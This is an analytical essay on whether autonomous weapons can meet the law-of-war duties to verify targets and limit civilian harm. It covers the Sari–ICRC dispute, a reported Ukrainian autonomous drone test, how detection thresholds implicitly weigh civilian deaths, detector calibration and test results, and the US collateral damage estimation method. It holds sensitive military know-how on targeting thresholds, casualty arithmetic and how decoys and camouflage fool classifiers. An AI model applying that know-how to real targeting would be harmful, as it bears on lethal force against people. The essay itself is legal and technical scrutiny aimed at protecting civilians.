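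The ICRC treats each time a weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack that began when the weapon was activated. A single launch may therefore have started several attacks or none, and nobody can tell how many until the weapon has finished operating.

The ICRC thinks some duties continue after launch. It wants attackers to keep their information current until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves, because the attacker must still cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC therefore proposes human supervision and tight limits on what the weapon can encounter.

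Article 57 obliges the attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the particular things that force will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone decide whether the shape in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have taken the same approach. When judges tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, they did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, and they found no credible intelligence about the specific target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

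Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target and its surroundings, judges how reliable that information is, and decides whether the target is legally a military objective. The fourth task is to confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier checks. In NATO's planned targeting cycle, headquarters does the first three tasks using a file, and the crew completes the fourth just before firing.

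An operator activating an autonomous weapon has no specific target to identify yet. People can establish in advance that self-propelled guns are lawful targets, but they cannot verify that a particular object is such a gun before the weapon has found it. Sari concludes that the duty to verify remains unmet until then. He says proportionality also remains unsettled, since nobody can estimate the harm around a target without knowing where it is.

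An armed force could deal with the open duties in three ways, all of which Sari finds costly:

- It could have the weapon send its sensor data back to a person who makes the remaining judgements, which slows the strike and requires a working link.
- It could automate those judgements, though he doubts that current AI can weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
- It could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. That demands less of the technology but rules out many strikes, especially where there are civilian buildings nearby.

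He then presses the ICRC on its claim that machines may never make legal assessments. If that is true, and if someone or something must classify the individual target after launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC would allow such weapons within limits.

Sari has the stronger argument on the text of Article 57. The treaty refers to the objects of an attack, and courts have examined them one by one. The ICRC's demand that users ensure every possible strike is lawful is also stricter than Article 57, whose drafters rejected the word "ensure". However, the ICRC softens this demand by counting only changes that users can reasonably foresee.

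But his conclusion leaves a gap, because a duty needs someone to perform it, and no person can do anything more once a weapon without a communications link has been launched. Sari replies that software may perform the remaining tasks. He argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves them for people, and that holding fire whenever the weapon's match is too weak gives the benefit of the doubt the treaty requires. Someone must still decide, no later than activation, that the software is good enough for the particular area, time of day and enemy. That decision closely resembles the advance assessment that the ICRC wants.

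The evidence that may support a decision to launch remains in dispute. Sari holds that the weapon's demonstrated ability to recognise its targets can be enough. The ICRC says that a technical feature does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. Sari partly agrees, holding that if people could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal, unless the delay would lose them nearly all the military advantage. On either view, an available drone crew would be a reason against launching the searching weapon in the case of the company under shellfire.

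### Radar signals and learned shapes

Some weapons leave much more of the verification to the machine than others. Sari compares the radar-seeking Harpy with his imagined version of the camera-guided SPICE-250. The table applies his four tasks to both.

| Task | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area and supply known radar signatures; the weapon listens for emissions | People choose the area and build the target profiles; the weapon scans the ground with its camera |
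| Judging reliability | People set the required certainty; software compares each emission with the library | People set the required certainty; software compares each object with features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide this for each type of target |
| Picking out the individual target | Software confirms the emitter and the weapon dives at once | Software classifies, ranks and tracks objects, then confirms the match before impact |

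The two weapons differ in how much the software's evidence proves. A radar is a target because of its emissions, so a matching signal indicates that a hostile radar is present and working at that moment. An enemy could still deceive the weapon with a transmitter that imitates a radar, perhaps on the roof of a clinic, but without deception, matching the signal is nearly the same as meeting the legal test.

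A camera registers outlines and surfaces, which are less direct evidence that a target is lawful than a radar's emissions are. The software has to infer from the outline that the object is a self-propelled gun, and people have assumed in advance that any such gun is worth destroying. The software might mistake an excavator for one because of its tracks and long arm. It could also correctly identify a burnt-out gun in a ditch. Destroying that gun again would bring no military advantage, so it is no longer a lawful target, yet the strike would kill a family sheltering behind it. A weapon that homes on radar emissions would not make this mistake with a wrecked radar, because the wreck does not emit.

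A match score of 95% measures how well an object fits the features the system has learned. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the object is a lawful target, which is the probability *p* stands for in Schmitt and Schauss's formula.

Sari identifies two further differences. First, the Harpy strikes as soon as it has confirmed a signal, whereas the camera-guided SPICE-250 may identify a vehicle some time before impact and must track it until then. If a self-propelled gun drives under some trees and a tractor comes out the other side, the earlier identification no longer applies. Second, the manufacturer says the SPICE-250 learns the characteristics of its targets. If a weapon could adjust its own target profiles or the certainty it requires, it might change the legal decision people had made rather than only apply it. This worry largely disappears if all the learning happens before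 people test and approve the profiles.

### The test near Bakhmut

In a reported Ukrainian test, the drones did very little of this sorting. In June 2026 the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had tried out fully autonomous drones about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The Ukrainian news site Главком relays the details in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator" and searched a set stretch of the front for anything to attack. The operators had no video and could not stop them. Crews flying piloted drones checked afterwards and concluded that the quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck.

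The evidence is thin. No footage of the attack exists, and Kokhanovskyy says he was not there, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. He also has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules against full autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones.

If his account is right, the protection of civilians depended mostly on the choice of area. Tom's Hardware quotes him telling New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed." Software with those instructions has to detect people and vehicles, but it does not have to tell soldiers from anyone else. In effect, the unit decided before launch that whatever moved in that area was the enemy's. That may be accurate for a short time over an emptied battlefield. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*,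 an account of the test, warns that attacking anything in an area takes careful planning and risks killing civilians or friendly troops.

The test meets neither side's standard for a proper check. It had the small area and short duration that the ICRC asks for, but the drones attacked people, and nobody can establish whether the soldiers they killed were already wounded or trying to surrender. On Sari's analysis, the drones picked out individual targets only in a minimal sense. The judges in the Milošević case had rejected the argument that the character of a zone can substitute for picking out individual targets.

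Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to identify and confirm the target in the final stage of an attack. The rule reserves for a person a task that nobody can complete at launch. Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing with drone companies whether to relax it.

Confining an autonomous weapon to a set area protects civilians only if none are in that area. In July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI and no link to an operator was launched to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them, because before activating the drone, the people who launched it had chosen a kind of object that is not military by nature, in a place where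 civilians were sheltering.

### What would settle the dispute

States could settle the legal part of the question with clearer treaty language. The June 2026 draft of the UN text called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that only a human may make it. If states chose one meaning in a treaty and specified whether an attack begins when the weapon is activated or when it selects its target, the treaty would bind its parties regardless of how they had previously read Article 57. A court could decide the same points, but it would need a case with good records of what the weapon detected and what its operators knew. The Bakhmut test apparently left no such records.

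Trials could settle some of the rest. Engineers could place wrecks, decoys and farm machinery among real guns, run the weapon over them in different weather, and compare its choices with those of drone crews who have the same view. If the weapon did as well as the crews, that would support Sari's claim that software can finish the check in places like the test range. If it did badly, commanders would have to rely on limits of area and time, as the ICRC advises. Trials would not persuade anyone who believes the law requires a human to make the judgement, however well a machine performs.

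## Can civilian protection be set as a detection threshold?

Anyone who accepts that software may complete the check must still specify when it can fire. Recognition software scores the strength of its evidence, usually between 0 and 1, so the rule is set as a numerical threshold. Supporters of built-in safeguards favour a threshold because engineers can inspect and test it. How well it protects civilians depends on what the score means and how many civilians are in the search zone.

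### From a score to a strike

A classifier, the software that sorts objects into types, reduces the picture of an object to measurements of edges, shapes and textures. It combines these into a raw total for each type it has learned, such as self-propelled gun, truck or tractor. A formula called softmax then turns the totals into scores that sum to 1, and a separate rule compares the relevant score with the target threshold. If an object scores 0.93 as a self-propelled gun, a weapon set to 0.90 attacks it, while a weapon with the same camera and software set to 0.95 flies on.

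The weapon makes a hit when it classes a military object as a target, a miss when it fails to, and a false alarm when it classes a civilian object as a target. The hit rate is the share of military objects that it classes as targets, and the false-alarm rate is the share of civilian objects that it classes as targets. Lowering the target threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. Engineers plot the two rates against each other for every possible threshold on a receiver operating characteristic curve. Changing the threshold only moves the weapon to another point on its curve. To get more hits without more false alarms, engineers need a better sensor, better software or a second look at the object.

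A civilian detector has the same kind of curve, but its errors have the opposite consequences. The weapon may fire if the detector misses a civilian, and it holds fire needlessly if the detector reports one who isn't there. Lowering the civilian-detection threshold makes the weapon react to fainter signs of a person, so it overlooks fewer people but loses more chances to strike. An operator who raised both thresholds, believing that more certainty is always safer, would make the weapon stricter about targets but less sensitive to civilians.

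A weapon passes many objects in one flight, so even a small false-alarm rate can make at least one false alarm likely. If the rate is 5% and the weapon passes 25 civilian trucks, the chance that it classes at least one as a target is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, provided its errors are independent. At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 22%.

Rosario (2007), in the US Air Force thesis *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, models a munition that sweeps an area containing one real target and a random number of false ones. He caps the probability of attacking a false target during the sweep, then calculates the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the real one. He calls the plot of that chance against the cap the Weapon Operating Characteristic. A commander can understand such a cap more easily than a score, because it describes the risk of the whole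 mission. But the calculation needs an estimate of how many false targets the area contains, which Rosario expects intelligence to supply. It also treats all false targets alike, so attacking a family's lorry counts the same as attacking an enemy decoy.

### The price inside a threshold

Suppose a weapon has found an object that is military with probability *p*. Let *B* be the value of a correct strike compared with holding fire, and *C* the cost of a wrongful one. (Earlier, *C* stood for the civilian-detection threshold. From here on it is a cost.) On average a strike is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and holding fire is worth nothing. Striking is better only if the first amount is positive, which means

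*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This is the same as Schmitt and Schauss's condition for a strike that would achieve the full effect the attacker wants. If the harm from a wrongful strike is 19 times the value of a correct one, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold of *t* acts as if one wrongful strike cancels out *t* / (1 − *t*) correct ones.

| Threshold | Correct strikes that one wrongful strike cancels out |
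|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Choosing a threshold therefore assigns a weight to civilian harm, even if nobody intended it to. An engineer might pick 0.95 because it is familiar from statistics. Lowering the threshold only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90, more than halves the weight given to a wrongful strike.

Many people find it repugnant to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, and the law of armed conflict gives no figures for doing so. But a force that accepted no risk of killing civilians by mistake would have to require complete certainty, and its weapon would never fire. Soldiers also accept this risk when they shoot at a vehicle they are only fairly sure is a military target. They can adjust how much risk they accept for each vehicle, whereas a single threshold treats a lone tractor driver and a bus with forty passengers the same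 way. The formula also sets no minimum level of certainty, so a separate minimum is needed to reflect the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

A similar calculation gives the civilian-detection threshold. Suppose the target is certainly military. Let *q* be the probability that a civilian is close enough to be killed, and *D* the weight given to that death. The strike's expected value is *B* − *qD*, so the weapon should hold fire once *q* reaches *B*/*D*. If *D* is 20 times *B*, it should hold fire once the chance that a civilian is there reaches 5%. The more weight a force gives to civilian deaths, the higher its target threshold and the lower its civilian-detection threshold should be.

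### The same setting in different places

The formula requires the probability that a particular object is military, which depends partly on how many military objects are nearby. Suppose weapons search a zone with 100 trucks for the ones carrying enemy soldiers, and strike every truck they class as a target. On a loose setting, the hit rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. On a strict setting, they are 80% and 1%.

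| Trucks in the zone | Setting | Military trucks struck | Civilian trucks struck | Share of strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 90 civilian | Loose | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 10 military, 90 civilian | Strict | 8 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1 military, 99 civilian | Loose | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |
| 1 military, 99 civilian | Strict | 0.8 | 0.99 | 45% |

The numbers of trucks struck are averages over many such zones. If *r* is the share of trucks that are military, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of strikes that are correct is *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

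Where only one truck in a hundred is military, about five of every six strikes under the loose setting hit civilian trucks, even though a manufacturer could fairly call that setting 95% accurate because it identifies 95% of each kind of truck correctly. The strict setting does much better, but more than half its strikes there still hit civilian trucks, and it misses a fifth of the military ones. For 95% of strikes there to be correct at the same 80% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, or one civilian truck in 2,350.

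In a zone where half of the trucks are military, even the loose setting gives 95% correct strikes, though the weapon would still hit 2.5 of the 50 civilian trucks on average. The choice of place can therefore raise the share of correct strikes far more than tightening the threshold in the mostly civilian zone, which raises it to only 45%. Only a zone with no civilians or civilian objects rules out false alarms at every setting, which strongly supports the ICRC's view that limits on place and time must come first. The comparison also supports those who say that no single threshold suits every mission.

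*Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007), another US Air Force thesis on this problem, describes a spreadsheet tool built to help the Air Force choose between recognition algorithms, using test scores for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Kerns points out that the usual curve gives the probability that the software will declare a target when one is there, but the user needs the probability that a target is there when the software declares one. He therefore added a second kind of curve and let users enter their own estimates of how common each type of object is, to see how much the answer changes. He also lets the software answer "unknown", which a weapon could treat as an order to hold fire.

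The weak point is the estimate of how common targets are. Nobody counts the civilian trucks in a search zone just before launch, and the mix of targets and civilian vehicles can change within an hour if villagers start to flee. The company under fire knows there is one self-propelled gun somewhere beyond the houses, but it may not know how many excavators and tractors are there too.

### When 95% does not mean 95%

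The calculations so far treat the score as a probability, which it may not be. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the standard example that about 60% of predictions with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct.

Softmax guarantees only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), a neural network that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle gave scores closer to 0 and 1 than its results justified. Engineers can correct this by comparing scores with known answers and moving the scores towards the middle, but the correction may fail when conditions no longer resemble those in the training pictures.

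A change in the mix of objects alone can stop a threshold from giving the intended protection. Suppose engineers calibrate a weapon on equal numbers of military and civilian trucks, so that a truck scoring 0.95 has a 95% chance of being military. In a zone where one truck in a hundred is military, a truck with the same score has about a 16% chance. To keep weighing one wrongful strike as heavily as 19 correct ones, the force would have to raise the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.9995, and few classifiers have had enough testing to show that their scores are reliable to the fourth decimal place.

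Detectors also become less reliable in bad weather and unfamiliar places. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments with detectors built for road scenes. In one, Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector on one collection of pictures and tested it on another, where it failed mainly by missing objects. In the other, Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's confidence scores. The correction still improved calibration in fog, but the detector became worse at locating objects. Neither method guarantees a particular miss rate in new conditions.

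If a target detector misses a gun in fog, the force loses a strike and the people near the gun are spared, but if a civilian detector misses people in fog, the weapon can fire on them. Missed targets can also endanger civilians indirectly, because a unit whose weapons keep returning without finding anything has a reason to lower the target threshold.

Errors can also go the other way. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), machine-learning radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, and may give a wrong class a high score. This finding concerns radars that classify echoes of their own signal, so it does not apply to the Harpy.

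Damage and deception are harder to correct for, because no set of training pictures covers everything an enemy might do. A gun with a broken barrel or a covering of branches scores lower than an intact, uncovered one. A good decoy may score higher than either, since its builder copied the shape the software was trained to detect. In that case, raising the threshold rules out real guns before decoys, and if the decoys stand beside houses, the people inside are in danger.

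Civilian objects can have military-looking parts too. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a submarine periscope whose software cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military because the boat's harpoon has raised the military score. The software warns the operator that its confidence is low and marks the harpoon on the picture, so the operator can spot the mistake. An autonomous weapon has no operator to warn, so its designers have to make it hold fire when the scores are close.

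Showing soldiers a threat score carries the risk that it may change how certain they need to be before calling someone an enemy. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had US soldiers in virtual reality decide from camouflage whether an approaching soldier was friend or enemy, and analysed the answers of 29 participants. When the camouflage was distinct and no score was displayed, the soldiers were careful about answering "enemy". For figures that started far away, an estimated 18% of those answers were wrong, compared with 38% of the "friendly" answers. When a row of ten dots showed the computer's estimate of the threat, errors among the "enemy" answers rose to about 33%, and the extra caution disappeared. The experiment was a game rather than real combat, and it involved no decisions about civilians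 as targets.

### What detectors achieve in tests

The most relevant recent test used the kind of target in the running example. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The research group included the Dutch research organisation TNO and the arms makers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. The 3,316 frames, taken from 80 videos, showed people, civilian cars and vans, tanks, troop carriers and two types of self-propelled howitzer. Some of the footage was filmed in snow or rain, and trees partly hid some objects.

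The group measured average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding more objects and reporting fewer that are not there. The best result was 29% overall and 27% from the air, but these figures are not the share of objects found. Some of the errors that lowered the score were harmless, as the detectors sometimes drew a box around a tank but left out the barrel. The results for small objects seen from the air are more worrying, because no detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels.

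Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. One detector's average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors still need training on military images, so a weapon maker with a large private collection of them should do better than these results. A more serious limitation for civilian protection is that the study merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, so a detector could get a perfect score without distinguishing a howitzer from a van.

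An earlier TNO study did test whether software could tell vehicles apart. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with text, on 18 classes of military vehicle. The researchers covered the pictures with simulated snow, rain, bars and other obstructions in steps of 5%. Fine snow and rain reduced accuracy more than large blocks did. With about 80% of the picture covered, one model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy to bars and 60 to rain.

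Extra training on military vehicles made a model much more accurate on clear pictures but barely more accurate in snow. When van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the last stage of the model, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56% to 88%. But the share of that accuracy it kept in snow, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the two figures shows that its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to 32%. Retraining the whole model reduced the problem but did not remove it. All 18 classes were military, so this test did not measure a false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles either.

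Older figures from the field also show lower accuracy in snow. Bloomberg reported in 2024, as relayed by Nordot, that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Project Maven's software about 60%, or 30% in snow. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* mentions an accuracy of about 80% for the programme's first algorithm, which analysts began using in 2017 on drone video of people, vehicles and buildings in the Middle East. Recognition has improved since. Such figures are hard to use for choosing a threshold because a single accuracy number combines misses with false alarms.

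General-purpose AI models can give written reasons for their answers, but those reasons may be wrong. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three small commercial models from 2025 in simulations where they directed drones against intruders and had to recognise harmless civilian drones from pictures. Each model got at least one wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a civilian drone hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", features that do not indicate hostility. These examples do not establish an error rate, and newer models may do better.

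The best evidence on finding people comes from search and rescue. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested whether a threshold set in one place still works in another. They used pictures from mountain searches at 15 locations, which they divided into three groups. For each group, they trained a standard detector on pictures from all but one of the locations outside the group. They used the remaining location to set a threshold that allowed a fixed number of false detections per picture. When they applied that threshold unchanged to the group's own locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as intended. A second model that rechecked the 16 best candidates in each picture raised the share of people found from 45% to 54%, but it did not reliably reduce false detections.

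Venkat and Anjali also filmed volunteers from a drone. From 117 metres, a person in red walking on pale gravel was among the detector's 16 strongest detections in up to 92% of frames. A motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches, was among the top 16 in at most 7.5%. With a bright vest, the figure reached 100% at one height. Only one or two people took part, at a single site, and clothing, posture, height and cover varied together, so the results don't show which mattered most. But people sheltering from shellfire keep still, stay under cover and seldom wear bright vests.

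Slower methods can do much better. Venkat and Anjali cite a drone that combined many thermal images to see through forest canopy and found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. It flew at a height of about 35 metres, at one metre per second. A drone watching a house for an hour might use such a method, but a munition flying towards a gun does not have time.

### Civilians in the same hiding place

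When a detector misses one civilian in a group, it is likely to miss the others. If it missed each person 20% of the time and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five members of a family would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A designer who assumed independence could conclude that groups are almost perfectly safe. But if the five are in the same cellar, they are all hidden together. If this happens in only one scene in ten, the chance of missing the whole family is at least 10%, more than 300 times the first estimate.

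Repeated looks have the same weakness. Thirty frames of a roof contain hardly any more information about the people under it than one frame does. False detections also repeat. In tests of a drone detector in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), they appeared in most of the images and clustered in the same parts of the picture, where reflections and fine background detail resembled drones. A second kind of sensor or a view from another side gives more independent evidence. Even then, a person in a deep cellar may be invisible to every sensor the weapon carries.

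Which threshold could protect civilians depends on how they come to be hit. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, an American research organisation. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, the people US forces aimed at were themselves civilians. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. A stricter target threshold could prevent some deaths of civilians mistaken for targets. It would not protect a family beside a correctly identified gun, whose safety depends on the civilian-detection threshold or on someone's estimate of who is nearby.

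CNA found that one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations was people or vehicles entering the target area unnoticed. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which narrows their view, and by the time they notice someone it may be too late to steer the weapon away. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that watches the surrounding area and alerts the crew when a new person appears. A second tool would compare the images used for the casualty estimate with new ones and flag changes, such as an extra car outside a house. A third would warn the crew if they were no longer following the original vehicle. They also propose software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross, which crews can miss because infrared cameras make colours hard to tell apart. Australian forces have tried this in the field.

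CNA designed these proposals mainly for people who decide each strike, and in that setting a low threshold causes little disruption. If the software mistakes a bush for a civilian, the operator checks the image and carries on. In an autonomous weapon, every such false detection would have to stop the attack, which would give commanders a reason to raise the civilian-detection threshold. A weapon with enough fuel could instead circle and look again. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who thought two people were burying a bomb in a road. The crew moved to another viewpoint, recognised the people as children and did not fire.

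In 2022 they found no military that was seeking new equipment specifically to protect civilians. Since then the software company Palantir has demonstrated a tool that detects civilians moving near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection. The retired general David Deptula praises such tools but expects them to be useless in a war with China, where forces might have to strike thousands of targets a day.

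### Who sets the number, and what outsiders can find out

Armies have used numerical thresholds for targets since long before machine learning. The US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), calls them target selection standards. Fire support staff write them with the intelligence section. Analysts use them to sort reports of enemy activity into targets, which the force may engage, and suspected targets, which somebody must confirm first.

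The standards cover how precisely the force knows the target's position, how large the target is, whether it is moving, and how old the report is. They vary with the weapon. In the manual's example, cannon artillery may need an enemy battery's position to within 150 metres, while one kilometre is enough for attack aircraft, presumably because the crew can look for the battery on arrival. The report's age matters because of dwell time, which is how long a target of that type normally stays in place. If a battery usually moves after 30 minutes and the report is 40 minutes old, analysts must verify it again.

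These standards are a partial precedent for a target threshold, since they show that staff officers can fix numbers in advance, adapt them to the weapon and send doubtful cases back for another look. But they measure whether a shell will land on the reported object, not whether that object is military. In some situations *FM 3-60* calls for positive identification as a separate step, without attaching a percentage to it.

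With newer software, as with the Harpy, the user sets the numbers. Palantir's check for civilian buildings searches a circle around a proposed target, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the user chooses the radius, the number of checks and most of the databases. Only the no-strike list is compulsory, and it can be out of date. The manufacturer still has a large influence because it decides what the scores mean and usually knows most about how they were tested. An officer who raises a threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 without the manufacturer's curve cannot know how many false alarms that prevents. Whether officers may change the threshold during an operation depends on command authority.

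Outsiders can find out little about any of this. Armed forces publish manuals that explain who writes the criteria and give invented examples. None appears to have published the target threshold of a deployed autonomous weapon, its false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles, or its civilian-detection threshold, if it has one. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the threshold could work out how much camouflage it needed. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how much weight a force has given to civilian harm. The French and Norwegian test footage is also restricted to members of the project that made it.

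### How much testing would be enough

Testers need many civilian objects to show that a false-alarm rate is low. A weapon with a rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 100 civilian trucks 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 trucks is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. To be 95% confident that it is, testers need about 300 trucks and no false alarms. For the rate of 0.04% that the mostly civilian zone required, they need about 7,000 trucks, again with no false alarms.

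Those trucks must also be separate cases, because frames that a drone takes seconds apart are nearly identical, and a detector trained on one will do well on the next. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test pictures in one published collection were exact copies of training pictures. With another collection, their detector found 33% of the people, but only 12% when they kept whole recordings out of the training. A defence ministry buying a weapon should therefore ask for results from places, seasons and vehicles that the manufacturer never used.

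With enough such trials, engineers could measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate for every setting in known conditions. They could also measure how much these rates change in snow or smoke, how often the weapon fails to detect people under trees and roofs, and whether a threshold set in one region works in another. If they found conditions in which no setting works, the software could block launches in those conditions.

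A commander cannot learn from trials how many civilian trucks will be in the search zone on the day of an attack, or what decoys the enemy will have built by then. Engineers might show that lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would destroy one more gun in ten and double the number of civilian vehicles hit. Someone would still have to decide whether that is acceptable, by weighing civilian lives against the value of destroying a gun that is firing on soldiers.

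## Can acceptable civilian harm be set as a number?

Since at least the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US armed forces have put a number on civilian harm in strikes that people plan. For years, the casualty estimate and a second number, the casualty cut-off value, together determined who could approve a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since made public, explains both in enough detail for outsiders to follow the arithmetic. Outsiders still cannot reproduce a real estimate, because the military keeps the tables of weapon effects on a classified network and the instruction's population table is blank.

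### How the US estimate works

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places its forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, dams, refugee camps and places of worship. Staff check every target against the latest version. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for fighting, but normally only the regional commander or the commander's delegate may change its status. Troops taking fire from a listed building do not have to wait for that change.

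Once someone has positively identified the target, staff draw a hazard area around the aim point, or around the outline of a larger target. Its radius combines the warhead's reach with the likely error in where the weapon lands. That error comes from the weapon's inaccuracy and uncertainty about the target's position. If the weapon lands within 3 metres of its aim point 90% of the time, and the target is within 4 metres of its reported position 90% of the time, the combined error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres.

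Staff then look for civilian objects inside the area, using images that should be no more than 90 days old. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the strike may go ahead under this method. If they find any, they move to the next level, which usually shrinks the area by restricting the choice of weapon.

| Level | Hazard area | Weapons allowed if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest, covering almost any conventional US weapon | Any of them |
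| 2 | The widest for guided weapons | Any guided weapon |
| 3 | The area for one warhead and fuze | That combination, or a warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The area in which blast could damage nearby buildings | For most bombs, only with a fuze that delays the burst until the bomb is underground or inside the target |
| 5 | The level 3 or 4 area, in which staff now count people | The weapon already analysed, if the count is within the cut-off |

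A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the edge of the area is where a person standing in the open has a 10% chance of a serious wound, so someone just outside it may face nearly that risk. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. If the level 3 area contains tents or other outdoor gathering places, the staff have to count people.

A shell that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but throws more fragments at anyone outside. Artillery shells cannot bury themselves before they explode, and the Joint Chiefs strongly discourage using them at level 4 or above. A company that needs help near an inhabited village should therefore get a guided bomb if one is available.

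At level 5, staff calculate the casualties for each affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that the inner half of the radius reaches, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. Population densities come from regional tables, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. A commander with better local information can use that instead.

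Suppose a self-propelled gun stands beside a two-storey house measuring 50 feet by 30, with 3,000 square feet of floor. The inner half of a bomb's radius reaches the house, and the whole radius covers half the floor area. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night, the estimate is 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3 casualties by day and 6 at night. If only the outer half of the radius covered the same floor area, the estimates would fall to 1 and 2 after rounding up.

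The count includes civilians whom the enemy has forced to act as human shields, but not people who volunteer. It includes the injured as well as the dead, although public discussion usually treats the cut-off as a number of deaths.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. The Joint Chiefs note in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, which fits what CNA found in Afghanistan. The estimated civilian harm from such a strike could be zero even if everyone killed was a civilian.

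This omission matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. Let *b* be the estimated number of bystanders killed, *t* the number of people in the object struck, and *p* the probability that the identification is right. If the strike kills everyone in the object, the expected number of civilian deaths is

*b* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

If a truck carrying five people on an empty road has a 90% chance of being military, the expected number of civilian deaths from striking it is 0 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. The US method would record zero, so a hundred such strikes would kill about 50 civilians without any single strike exceeding even a cut-off of zero.

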